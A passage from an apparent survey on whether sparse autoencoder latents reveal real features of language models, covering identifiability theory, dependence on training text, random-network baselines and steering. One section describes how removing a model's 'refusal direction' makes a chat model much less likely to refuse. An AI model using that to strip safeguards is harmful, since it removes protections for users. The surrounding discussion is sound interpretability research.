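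There is better evidence that Choi and colleagues' method finds structure, because it recovered the known features almost perfectly in all 16 of their artificial settings, including those where ordinary SAEs failed. On real networks, its average similarity between runs was 0.84, only 1.9% above that of the best existing method. They suggest that real activations may contain more concepts than the artificial ones, or may not be sparse sums of directions.

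## When activations can single out one dictionary

If two training runs produce different dictionaries, better training might make them agree, unless several dictionaries reach the lowest possible loss. A dictionary is identifiable if the activations and the training objective determine a single best solution, apart from trivial changes such as reordering the latents or flipping the signs of a direction and its coefficients.

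Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, distinguish two kinds of identifiability. A model is statistically identifiable if training it on unlimited data would give the same result every time. It is structurally identifiable if that result would also match whatever generated the data.

PCA shows that a method can have the statistical kind without the structural kind. Suppose that two independent, equally variable properties have the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). With unlimited activations, PCA always returns (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, −0.89), up to sign. Neither is a direction that generated the activations, because PCA's components must be at right angles and the true directions are not.

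Retraining with new seeds can therefore test only statistical identifiability, and the test is imperfect because training may miss a unique best solution. Testing structural identifiability requires knowing what generated the activations, which researchers know only when they constructed the activations themselves. It also requires that a true dictionary exist.

### Rotated factors

Psychologists met this problem about a century ago in factor analysis, which explains correlations between test scores by a few underlying abilities, called factors. A loading measures how strongly a test depends on a factor. Here are two sets of invented loadings for two verbal tests and two number tests:

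| Tests | Verbal ability | Numerical ability | or: General ability | Verbal minus numerical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Number | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.71 | −0.42 |

If the factors are uncorrelated, the correlation between two tests is the sum of the products of their loadings on each factor. Both sets of loadings give 0.68 for two tests of the same kind and 0.32 for a verbal test and a number test, apart from rounding. The general factor and the contrast are the two abilities rotated by 45°, and every other rotation fits equally well. We therefore can't tell from the correlations whether people have a general ability or two separate ones.

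In the 1930s the American psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed choosing the rotation with "simple structure", in which each test depends on few factors. Here that favours verbal and numerical ability. An L1 penalty on the loadings would favour the same rotation, since the absolute loadings for each test sum to 1.0 in the first set and 1.13 in the second. An SAE applies its preference for sparsity to the code instead. Both Thurstone's rule and an SAE's penalty select a solution whether or not the world has the structure they favour.

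Data sometimes contain evidence that correlations don't capture. If two independent properties both follow bell curves with the same variance, a plot of their values is a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. If both are usually absent, most points lie on a cross whose arms show the two directions. ICA uses such departures from bell curves to choose a rotation. Nelson and colleagues tried this on two separately trained copies of Pythia 160M. They measured the mismatch between the copies after only reordering the dimensions, and again after the best possible rotation. Applying ICA to each copy separately closed about a quarter of the gap between the two measurements. For one type of image network, it closed nearly 60%. The shape of the activations' distribution therefore helps to fix the directions, though far from completely.

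### Unique codes and unique dictionaries

An SAE's dictionary has more directions than the space has dimensions, so the first question is whether a known dictionary gives each activation only one code with at most k active latents. It does if every set of 2k directions is linearly independent, which is called the spark condition. Linear independence means that no weighted sum of the directions is zero unless every weight is zero. If two different codes gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would give a sum of at most 2k directions, with nonzero weights, that equals zero.

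The three directions 120° apart in the plane meet this condition only for k = 1. With k = 2, d₁ + d₂ equals −d₃, so one activation has two codes. An ordinary SAE's coefficients can't be negative, which rules out −d₃ and leaves each point in the plane with just one code. But the same three directions rotated by 60° can also rebuild every point, so unique codes don't guarantee a unique dictionary.

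Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that a dictionary can be unique too. Suppose each activation combines at most k directions from a dictionary that meets the spark condition, and the sample contains enough varied activations for every combination of k directions. Then any dictionary of the same size that reconstructs every activation exactly, with at most k active latents for each, must be the original, except possibly for the order and scale of its directions.

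The case k = 2 shows why. If "dog" and "loud" occur together in varying strengths, their activations fill a plane. Those for "dog" and "red" fill another plane, and the two planes meet only along the "dog" direction. A rival dictionary must have a pair of directions spanning each plane. If it has no more directions than the original, it can do this for every pair only by placing one along each line where the planes meet. McAllister's infinitely many patterns are reduced to one here, but only because the remainder must be zero and someone has fixed k and the size of the dictionary.

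The theorem requires a great deal of data. One version needs k + 1 random activations for each combination of k directions. For ten directions with two active, that is 3 × 45 = 135 activations. For 16,384 directions with 64 active, it is about 10¹⁸², while the longest training runs of Gerasimov and colleagues used 10¹⁰ tokens. Hillar and Sommer note that far fewer samples seem to be enough in computer experiments. The need for every combination to appear is harder to dismiss, because no amount of ordinary text contains every combination of 64 properties.

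### The numbers for a typical SAE

Checking every set of 2k directions is impossible for a large dictionary, so mathematicians also use a cruder condition that needs only one number. Let μ be the largest overlap between any two directions, measured by cosine similarity and ignoring sign. Codes are unique if

k < (1 + 1/μ) / 2

The core of the proof in *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) is that a weighted sum of 2k directions can be zero only if the other 2k − 1 terms cancel the one with the largest coefficient. Each can cancel at most a fraction μ of it, so they can't cancel it completely if (2k − 1)μ is less than 1.

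Packing many directions into a small space forces some of them to overlap. For d directions in n dimensions, the Welch bound says that

μ ≥ √[(d/n − 1) / (d − 1)]

With 16,384 directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, this gives √(20.33 / 16,383), or about 0.035. The condition for unique codes becomes k < 14.7, so even the best possible dictionary of this size guarantees unique codes only for up to 14 active latents, while Gerasimov and colleagues used 64.

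An actual dictionary would do worse. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a set of artificial tests for SAEs, notes that the overlap between random directions is typically around 1/√n, or 0.036 here, but that some pairs overlap more by chance. Among the 134 million pairs in this dictionary, the largest overlap would be about 0.2, which would reduce the guarantee to two active latents. A single pair with an overlap of 0.5 would reduce it to one.

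The codes can still be unique despite these figures, because the guarantee is sufficient but not necessary. It allows for a worst case in which every overlap is as large as possible and all of them add together, which practically never happens with random directions. Any 768 random directions in 768 dimensions are almost certainly linearly independent, so the spark condition holds for up to 384 active latents, and 64 is well within that limit.

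The spark condition, however, applies only when reconstruction is exact. Two directions with a similarity of 0.995 are linearly independent, yet replacing one with the other at strength 1 moves the activation by only 0.1. An SAE that explains 89% of the variance leaves an error about a third as long as a typical activation's distance from the average, so it can easily confuse such directions. For a dictionary to remain unique despite noise, sets of its directions must be nearly perpendicular, not just linearly independent.

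Some features may also violate the spark condition. In the toy model that Gerasimov and colleagues used to explain recurring subspaces, 20 features lie in one plane, so any three of them are linearly dependent. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for that model, even with perfect data, or for a network that uses many directions in a small subspace.

### An SAE designed to be identifiable

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, try to make SAEs meet conditions of this kind. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if, with unlimited data, separate runs give almost the same dictionary and almost the same codes, up to order and sign. Their definition includes the codes because a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes. For example, take a dictionary containing these four directions:

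(1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45), (0.45, 0.89)

The activation (1, 1) is the sum of the first two dictionary vectors and also, up to rounding, 0.75 times the sum of the last two. Both codes use two latents, so the TopK training objective doesn't distinguish between them, and two encoders that shared this dictionary could still encode the activation differently. Nelson and colleagues generalise the example to any k of at least two. Their theorem shows that such dictionaries exist, but not that SAEs learn them.

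They also prove a positive result. Two SAEs will have nearly the same dictionary and codes if both reconstruct almost every activation well and meet three further conditions:

- Latents that fire on the same input, or on any two inputs taken together, have nearly perpendicular directions.
- Latents occur in enough different combinations.
- For each combination, the strengths vary over a whole region of values.

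The last condition replaced a weaker one after Nelson and colleagues translated the proof into Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs, and found a gap. The new condition excludes a network that represents colour and shape only as present or absent.

The condition on combinations excludes a more common case, dictionaries with complete hierarchies. It requires that, for every latent, some two inputs share that latent and no other. But if one latent fires on dogs and another on all animals, any two inputs that share the dog latent also share the animal latent. The theorem therefore doesn't cover these hierarchies, which are where absorption occurs.

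Nelson and colleagues changed the TopK design in three ways. They let coefficients be negative, so one latent can replace two with opposite directions. They added a penalty on overlap between the latents most likely to fire together. In one version, they also replaced the simple encoder with one that refines its code in five steps. They tested the changes on artificial activations made from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, and on real activations from Pythia 160M with the same dimensions and dictionary size. The table gives the average similarity between matched directions from different runs and the overlap between their codes. Overlap is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

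| Design | Artificial: directions | Artificial: codes | Pythia: directions | Pythia: codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Negative coefficients allowed | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Also penalises overlap | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Also uses five-step encoder | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

On artificial activations, the full design is almost perfectly stable, with reconstruction error close to zero. Part of its advantage over TopK comes from the test itself, because about half of the true coefficients were negative and an ordinary TopK SAE can't represent those with a single latent. On Pythia, the full design is the least stable of the four, even though it reconstructs the activations best. In a code with 40 active latents, an overlap of 0.38 means two runs agree on about 22 of them. The results for DINOv2, an image network, are similar.

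Nelson and colleagues think the main remaining obstacle is that training doesn't find the best solution. That could be right, but the results would look much the same if Pythia's activations were not sparse sums of fixed directions. The reconstruction error on Pythia is also far from zero, so the theorem doesn't guarantee stability there. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't show that an SAE has recovered the true source of the activations.

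They also argue that if two SAEs find different candidate mechanisms, at most one can be correct. This is true only if each dictionary is meant to be complete. Otherwise, a network's most common features might be identifiable even if the dictionary as a whole is not.

### Testing for atomic features

In their atomic theory, Peng and colleagues make a partial claim of this kind, that even a small dictionary recovers the most frequent features. Their theorem guarantees recovery of a feature if it occurs more often, by some constant factor, than all the features that don't fit in the dictionary combined. If the frequency of features falls with the square of their rank, the number guaranteed to be recovered grows only with the square root of the dictionary size, and is on the order of 128 for a dictionary of 16,384. In simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share.

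Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, one from Google and one from Nvidia, that turn a whole text into one vector. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million texts. As the theory predicts, many latents persisted as the dictionary grew. In the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the latents for Google's model and 69.4% for Nvidia's had a match in all five larger dictionaries, at the usual threshold of 0.7.

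Pairs of dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their latents. PCA directions from the same collections almost never matched (the median was 1%), so similar text isn't enough to make every method produce matching directions across collections.

Peng and colleagues tested whether general latents lost through splitting return in larger dictionaries, using three hierarchies with known categories: the first letters of words, places, and species. On average, SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents were best at detecting categories at every level. For texts beginning with "a", the general latent got worse as the dictionary grew and then recovered, as predicted. But the larger SAEs also had more active latents, up to 128 compared with 32 in the smallest. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest, the dip disappeared. Splitting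 in this case may therefore result more from too strict a limit on active latents than from dictionary size.

These results count against the view that latents are mostly accidents of dictionary size. They give weaker support to the view that there is a definite list of features. The theory predicts "many" matches but gives no number, so we can't judge how well 70% fits it. There are about 3,000 matched latents, and the comparison doesn't test most of the 131,072 latents in the largest dictionary. All the SAEs also shared a design, so a shared bias could lead them to find the same frequent patterns, as happens with PCA in the example with two properties. Peng and colleagues propose testing activations inside language models next, where most of the evidence of instability comes from.

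### Changing the network to fit the dictionary

If a network's activations don't single out one dictionary, researchers can retrain the network to bring its activations closer to doing so. Barez and colleagues think large overlaps between directions are probably unavoidable in ordinary language models, and they mention retraining around a fixed SAE as a possible way forward.

Miller and colleagues did this with Gemma 2 2B. They started from an existing SAE with 65,536 latents, 20 of them active at a time, and trained it further on mathematics problems with a penalty on overlap between directions. Then they froze the dictionary, inserted the SAE halfway through the network so that all information had to pass through it, and adjusted the rest of the network to work with it. The penalty didn't significantly change accuracy on school mathematics problems.

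The penalty did make replacing one latent with another more reliable. Miller and colleagues replaced the latent for one man's first name with the latent for another while the network solved word problems. With the strongest penalty, the new name appeared in the answer 74.9% of the time, compared with 62.2% for a network retrained in the same way without the penalty. When they replaced the latent for "Mike" with one for aquariums, the network wrote about Aquaman and still got the sum right.

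It is unclear whether the codes became unique. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so the Welch bound for this dictionary is 0.0205, and the coherence guarantee could in principle cover up to 24 active latents. To cover the 20 used here, the largest overlap would have to be below 1/39, or 0.0256, which is only slightly above that minimum. The penalty reduces the average overlap without controlling the largest one. Miller and colleagues present low overlap as a possible route to identifiable features, but they don't report whether training with other seeds produces the same dictionary.

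Even complete success in retraining a network to use a dictionary wouldn't show that the original network used it. The latents are parts of the retrained Gemma's computation, because Miller and colleagues built the network so that nothing can bypass them. They found that each latent they examined kept its meaning whatever the strength of the penalty, and took this as a sign that retraining had not altered the concepts. But all the versions started from the same SAE, which could by itself explain why the meanings stayed the same. The experiment shows that Gemma can be retrained to use this dictionary with little loss in its mathematical performance. Another dictionary might have worked just as well, and Miller and colleagues didn't try one from a different seed.

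## Whether features come from the training text

A latent that recurs under every seed may still reflect the text rather than the network. Every activation is a network's response to a piece of text, so patterns in the text appear in the activations whether or not the network uses them. An SAE's loss does not distinguish these patterns from what the network has learned.

Text affects a latent first when the network learns from its own training text, and again when researchers run other text through the network to train the SAE. If a latent fires on "no longer" because the network has learned how that phrase works, the latent tracks a property of the network, even though the network learned that property from text. The worry is that some latents would appear whatever the network had learned, because the text used to train the SAE has patterns of its own.

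### Structure that the network does not use

Some interpretability researchers distinguish features of the activations, which compactly describe the activations' statistical structure, from features of the model, which the model's computations use. An SAE for one layer is trained to reconstruct that layer's activations from few latents, and this objective doesn't depend on what later layers do. The researchers conclude that such an SAE will probably find features of the activations, including some that later layers ignore.

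Suppose a network receives two numbers, x and y, and adds them. In all the examples that researchers run through it, y equals x². The network doesn't use this relationship, but the inputs lie on a curve, and an SAE may learn latents for separate stretches of it. Those latents could have accurate labels and recur under every seed, even though the curve is a property of the examples rather than the network. If someone enters (2, 1), the network still correctly outputs 3, but the SAE may have no latent that fits.

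Unused structure can also come from the network's own calculations. Suppose that a layer computes x² for whole numbers up to 3 with three neurons, ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x − 2). The next layer adds the first value to twice each of the others, so it responds only to the direction (1, 2, 2). For x = 3, the neurons have the values (3, 2, 1), and the sum is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. But an SAE can rebuild the activations (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 1) most sparsely with one latent for each, and the directions of these latents have cosine similarities of only 0.33, 0.60 and 0.80 to (1, 2, 2). A researcher could find (1, 2, 2) in the next layer's weights here, but this would be much harder in a layer where thousands of such calculations share neurons.

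One reply is that researchers need the text, because weights alone don't reveal what a direction means. The same weights could separate A from B in a harmless task or a dangerous one, depending on what A and B are. Another reply is that a network that predicts text well must have captured much of its structure, so the two sets of features should overlap. The overlap is only partial, though, because training doesn't favor keeping regularities that don't improve the network's predictions.

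These replies justify using text to interpret a direction, but not relying on patterns in activations to decide which directions the network uses. The researchers who raised the problem suggest supplementing activations with information about later layers, as Braun and colleagues did when they trained SAEs partly on the network's output, or decomposing the weights directly. Their argument shows that an SAE could mistake unused structure for the network's features, but how often this happens has to be tested empirically.

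### The refusal direction

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of the effect of training text, using the refusal direction in a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. This direction is the model's average activation at the end of harmful instructions minus its average at the end of harmless ones. It is called the refusal direction because removing it from the activations makes a chat model much less likely to refuse.

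They then trained two SAEs on the same layer with identical settings, using 32,768 latents and 400 million training tokens for each. One used the Pile, a large collection of mostly ordinary text, and the other used conversations with chatbots. They put both texts into the model's chat format, so the format alone can't explain differences between the SAEs. One latent from the chat SAE approximated the refusal direction better than 32 latents from the Pile SAE did. It fired at the ends of harmful requests, whereas the closest latent in the Pile SAE fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". This would have been hard to predict from the usual reconstruction score, since the Pile SAE still explained 75% of the variance on chat text, compared with 81% for the chat SAE.

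Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful instructions are too rare in the Pile for the SAE to learn a latent for them. If so, the training text explains why the latent was missing. The feature still belonged to the network, because the team had found its direction without an SAE and the network's refusals depended on it.

Experiments with known features support this explanation. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. The rarest direction appeared in about 3 activations per million and the most common in about 6 per hundred. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents, one for each direction, and the correct average sparsity. A TopK SAE recovered 43% of the directions and three other designs recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. Yet every design explained about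 71% of the variance. The absence of a latent for a feature is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks that feature, especially if the feature is rare in the training text.

Kissane and colleagues also trained SAEs on the base version of Qwen, which had not yet been trained as a chatbot. An SAE trained on chat text run through the base model reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on Pile text run through the chat model itself. For this purpose, the choice of text mattered more than the choice of network. The latent may mostly describe the text, or the base model may already have represented harmful requests, and chat training may only have connected that representation to refusing. Running the same chat text through a Qwen with random weights would help to distinguish these explanations. The study also used only one SAE for each combination of text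 and network, so some of the differences could be due to the seed.

### Text that the network writes

If unfamiliar text gives an SAE misleading latents, researchers could train it on text that the network writes itself. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, gave each network only the marker that opens a text and recorded what it generated, usually about 100 million tokens. They trained two SAEs with different seeds on each text and counted how many latents matched at the usual threshold of 0.7. For two sizes of Pythia, they compared this with three collections of instructions and answers, which Pythia had not been trained to handle:

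| Training text | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the same network | 71.5% | 29.1% |
| Written by the other Pythia network | 68.9% | 22.9% |
| Alpaca | 71.4% | 22.3% |
| Open-Instruct | 71.3% | 22.1% |
| FLAN | 61.1% | 12.8% |

The larger network's own text gave clearly more stable latents. On the smaller network, the advantage over Alpaca and Open-Instruct was too small to be meaningful with two seeds. The advantage disappeared against ordinary text. On five other networks, SAEs trained on the Pile were always more stable than those trained on the network's own text, by margins from almost nothing to about four percentage points. Cho and colleagues think this is because ordinary text already resembles what these networks learned from and is more varied. Their generated texts began with few different words, and Gemma's first tokens covered only 0.4% of its vocabulary.

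They also counted "fake features", defined as latents that fire more than 10% of the time on random token sequences. Training on the network's own text reduced their share in five of seven networks. But "fake" is too strong a name, because a latent that fires on random tokens may track something present in any text, such as a token's position. The definition also excludes a latent that fires only on a common phrase, even if the network does nothing with the phrase.

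These experiments compare seeds within each text, so they don't show whether different texts lead to the same latents. Peng and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing dictionaries trained on different text collections. Many latents recurred, but many others did not. The network's own text still contains patterns of human language, because the network has learned to imitate them.

### How much text is enough

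In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of text but kept its source fixed. They trained four SAE designs on activations from Gemma 2 2B, Pythia 160M and Qwen3 8B. They kept 1%, 5%, 10% or all of the activations as text passed through each network, which gave samples of 5, 25, 50 and 500 million tokens. They chose the smaller samples either at random or by farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the activation farthest from those already chosen.

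SAEs trained on random samples of 25 or 50 million tokens usually reconstructed activations almost as well as those trained on 500 million. Even with 5 million tokens, reconstruction was only modestly worse. Scores for finding a known concept with a single latent also changed little. But the latents were much less similar, as these results for Gemma show. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that limits the number of active latents across a batch of tokens instead of per token.

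| Tokens | BatchTopK: same partner | BatchTopK: strict match | ReLU: same partner | ReLU: strict match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

A latent has the "same partner" when matching by encoder weights and matching by directions both pair it with the same latent in the 500-million-token dictionary. A strict match also requires both similarities to exceed 0.7, as in Paulo and Belrose's test. A latent and its partner can still fire on different things. One latent fired on the word "average", while its partner fired on mathematical formatting.

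Some of this agreement may come from the starting weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the latent has the same index number in both dictionaries. With thousands of latents, such matches would be very unlikely unless both runs began with the same random weights. How much the smaller samples reduced training is also unclear, because the paper reports both a fixed number of training steps and using each activation only once.

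Ghosh and colleagues prove that a large enough random sample of the activations should yield the same dictionary as the full set, if the objective has a single best dictionary and training finds it. The mismatches therefore mean that either the samples were too small or one of the theorem's conditions didn't hold. They don't suggest that latents merely describe the text, because a random sample contains the same patterns as the full set.

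Farthest-point sampling, by contrast, changes which patterns are common. At 5 million tokens, it selected Gemma activations that were 29% longer than average. The resulting SAEs tended to reconstruct activations less well, but their latents scored better on automatic interpretability in 79% of comparisons with SAEs trained on random samples of the same size. Researchers can therefore make latents easier to label by changing the sample, without changing the network.

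### Networks with random weights

To test whether patterned text is enough to produce interpretable latents, researchers can keep the text and remove what the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia networks of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs, mostly on 100 million tokens, on these versions of each network:

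- the trained network
- a network with random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones, either with or without the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input)
- the network as it was before any training
- a control with trained weights, in which every occurrence of a token received a new random vector.

Language models labeled 100 latents from each SAE, then used each label to judge whether the latent fired on highlighted tokens. In the largest Pythia, the label scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored near chance. Reconstruction scores were often similar too. In the smallest networks, labels scored lower for the random versions, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores distinguish trained from random single-layer networks.

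The control supports the earlier explanation that a random network's latents are easy to label because the network represents different words differently. Without a consistent vector for each word, the latents were almost impossible to label, even in a network with learned weights. Although the random networks had learned nothing, one of their latents fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving" and "Tony Stark".

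The trained networks did have a different kind of latent, which an average interpretability score doesn't show. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained networks, the spread increased in later layers, and some latents that fired on many different tokens still had accurate labels. In random networks, most latents responded to one or a few tokens, and those with a wider spread usually had worse labels. A latent that fires on many words with a common meaning is therefore better evidence of learning than one that fires on a single word.

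Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for why an SAE works on a random network at all. The text may already be sparse, in the sense that each passage involves only a few of the many things that texts can be about, and random weights may preserve this. If an input is x = Dz, where z is a sparse code and D is a matrix of directions, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

A random network may preserve the sparse code in its inputs while changing the directions. Alternatively, it may make its inputs sparser. In toy experiments, passing even unstructured inputs through a small random network made them easier to code sparsely. The experiments gave some support to both explanations. Under either explanation, an SAE's ability to code a trained network's activations sparsely is weak evidence that the network learned to represent concepts that way.

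### Stability without learning

Gerasimov and colleagues also retrained SAEs with different seeds on their GPT-2 with random weights. They call this control a "dead-salmon" baseline, after a well-known scan that seemed to show brain activity in a dead fish. The labels could still score highly, but most latents were unstable over a wide range of matching thresholds. With the same SAE design and settings, a large share of the latents from a trained GPT-2 were stable over that range.

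This is evidence against the view that latents recur only because the text is patterned, since the text was the same for both networks. It is also slightly surprising, because if a random network represents each word consistently, we might expect every run to find a latent for "Stark". One possible reason is that GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens and these dictionaries had only 16,384 latents. Runs on the random network may have settled on different words or groups of words, whereas in a trained network related words share directions. If so, a dictionary larger than the vocabulary might be stable even on an untrained network, and stability would then be weaker evidence of learning.

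The control also compares whole dictionaries, so it can't show where any particular stable latent came from. Another weakness, mentioned earlier, is that random weights change the overall distribution of activations. Heap and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison by preserving the mean and variance of the weights, but they did not test whether latents recurred across seeds, and nobody seems to have combined the two designs.

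### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept trained networks, mainly Gemma 2 2B, and restricted the SAE instead. When they froze its directions at random values, explained variance for one SAE design fell from 0.85 to 0.58. In a milder version, each direction could move as long as it kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. This version explained 0.79 of the variance. With another SAE design, its labels scored almost as highly as those of a fully trained SAE.

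The milder restriction leaves more room for learning than it may seem. If r is a latent's starting direction and f is a feature's direction at right angles to it, the latent can move to

0.8r + 0.6f

This latent has a similarity of 0.8 to r and 0.6 to f, so it may have learned a good deal about the feature. Two runs with unrelated starting directions could both do this, but the similarity between their latents would be only about 0.36, too low to count as a match. Retraining could therefore reveal a restriction that barely affects the label scores.

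Freezing the encoder is a stricter test of the labels, because training can then change which texts make a latent fire only by adjusting a threshold. Even so, about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7. A random direction in a trained network's activations will sometimes pick out text that people can describe. A large dictionary also makes it easy to find a latent for a chosen concept, since some of its 73,728 latents will correlate with almost any concept by chance. In one comparison, the best single latent identified concepts with an accuracy of 0.70 whether the directions were trained or frozen.

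### Missing latents and patterned text

Training text can therefore lead researchers to conclude that a network lacks a feature when the text hardly ever elicited it, as could have happened with refusals in the Pile. It can also lead them to conclude that a network has a feature when the latent exists only because of a pattern in the text. More text of the same kind may reveal a rare feature, but it won't remove a misleading pattern.

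If researchers suspect that a latent for some property is missing, they can add text that contains the property to the training text. If a new latent then appears, that is good evidence that the old text was the reason it was missing, although the latent could describe only the added text. Researchers can also train a probe for the property, as Chanin and colleagues did for first letters, but a probe may find information that the network never uses.

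Researchers who suspect that a latent only reflects a pattern in the training text can test this by changing the text. Suppose that nearly every percent sign in the text comes from a financial report, and that an SAE has one latent for both percent signs and financial language. Researchers could add recipes that contain percent signs and financial reports that don't. If a retrained SAE has separate latents instead of the combined one, the combination came from the text.

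Researchers who look for the latent in a network with random weights have to match latents by the inputs on which they fire, because directions in the two networks aren't comparable. Finding a counterpart would show that the text and a network with random weights are enough to produce such a latent. The trained network could still have a corresponding feature, since it needs to recognise individual words to predict text.

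## What steering and ablation show about the network

Even if a pattern in the training text explains why an SAE learned a latent, the network may still use the latent's direction. Researchers can test this by changing the activations and observing the output. Many treat a successful change as the best evidence that a latent reveals a feature, and Hacking's best-known argument for the reality of electrons seems to support this view.

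### Hacking's argument from manipulation

A physicist at Stanford once told Hacking about an experiment to look for quarks, which have a fraction of an electron's charge. It required changing the charge on a small ball of niobium, a metal, and the physicist explained that they did this by spraying the ball with electrons or positrons. Hacking drew the moral that "if you can spray them then they are real". He developed the argument in *Experimentation and scientific realism*, a later chapter of the book in which he discussed created phenomena. His main example there is a device that fires electrons with aligned spins, which physicists used to study weak neutral currents. The argument has roughly four steps:

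1. Physicists know a few simple facts about electrons, such as their charge and spin.
2. They use these facts to build devices that control electrons reliably.
3. They use the devices to investigate something else, such as neutral currents.
4. Anything people can use in this way is real, so electrons are real.

Boaz Miller, in *What is Hacking's Argument for Entity Realism?*, distinguishes five readings of Hacking's argument. On one, the existence of electrons is the only good explanation of the physicists' success. But Hacking denied that he was inferring that electrons exist from this success, as someone might believe a hypothesis because it passed a test. By the time physicists build the device, they take the existence of electrons for granted and use them to study something else.

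*Five Theses on Instrumental Realism* (Baird 1988) draws a weaker conclusion: reliable intervention guarantees that something real is there, even if we have misdescribed it. In 1783 James Watt wrote a recipe for making water by igniting one part "pure air" and two parts phlogiston with an electric spark. The recipe works because the gas he called phlogiston was hydrogen, although no substance has all the properties that earlier chemists had attributed to phlogiston.

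Quasi-particles are a harder case for the fourth step. When an electron is missing from a crystal, the gap, called a hole, can move like a positive charge. Physicists manipulate holes and use them to explain why the Hall voltage in zinc has an unexpected sign. The philosopher Axel Gelfert concludes that some things people can manipulate are not real. *Are quasi-particles real?* (2010), a post on a physics blog, instead supports Falkenberg's view that quasi-particles are as real as a share price, which isn't an illusion even though it isn't a separate object. A latent could likewise correspond to a real pattern across many neurons without being a separate part of the network.

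### The Golden Gate Bridge

In May 2024 Anthropic gave the best-known demonstration of steering with an SAE. Its researchers found a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held it far above its usual strength, Claude brought the bridge into answers about other subjects and described itself as the bridge. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) recounts another example from the same research. Claude normally advised walking when asked for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street. When the researchers set a latent for transit infrastructure to five times its maximum value, Claude advised walking across the bridge.

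A parallel argument for latents would go like this:

1. A latent fires on a kind of text that people can describe, such as mentions of the bridge.
2. Adding its direction to the activations changes the output as the description predicts.
3. If adding a direction has the predicted effect, the network uses that direction to represent what the description says.
4. The latent therefore reveals a feature of the network.

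This differs from Hacking's argument because the researchers are testing the description of a feature, not using an established feature to study something else. Ronge and colleagues quote an Anthropic team that turned latents up and down to verify its interpretations. That can be a good test, but Hacking said he was not making that kind of inference.

The third step is the doubtful one, because a network can respond to a direction that it doesn't normally use. Suppose that a network's output is

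y = a + ReLU(b − 5)

and that b is 1 on French text and 0 on other text. An SAE could have a latent for b, with the accurate label "French". Raising b to 10 always increases y by 5, so steering works every time. But on ordinary text b never exceeds 1, and whether it is 0 or 1 makes no difference to y.

### Steering, ablation and interchange

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to an activation, and the researcher chooses the multiple. Ablation removes the direction or the latent's contribution. Interchange runs the network on one input but gives the latent the value it had on another. In the example, neither ablating b on French text nor copying its value from French text into a run on English text changes anything. Both results correctly suggest that the network doesn't use b.

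Ablation can miss a direction that the network uses. Suppose the output is the larger of a and b, the values along two directions, and that both are 1 on French text and 0 on English. Ablating b on French text has no effect because a is still 1, but copying b's French value into English text raises the output to 1. If the output is the smaller of the two, ablating b on French text lowers it, but copying b's French value into English text has no effect because a is still 0. Researchers therefore need to copy values both from French text into English and from English text into French.

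*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) classifies such evidence with a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. If a latent fires before refusals, it predicts them. If changing the latent causes refusals, the latent is a "control handle" for refusals on the prompts tested. Neither result shows that the latent is the network's mechanism for refusing, because other parts of the network might do the same job. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported.

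They treat claims about what would have happened on a particular prompt as a further category, and regard most of them as impossible to verify without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for a specific edit. Researchers can rerun a network on the same prompt, changing one value and keeping everything before it the same, which nobody can do with a patient or an economy. It is harder to know whether the edit resembles anything that happens when the network runs normally.

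### Abstaining from questions about unknown things

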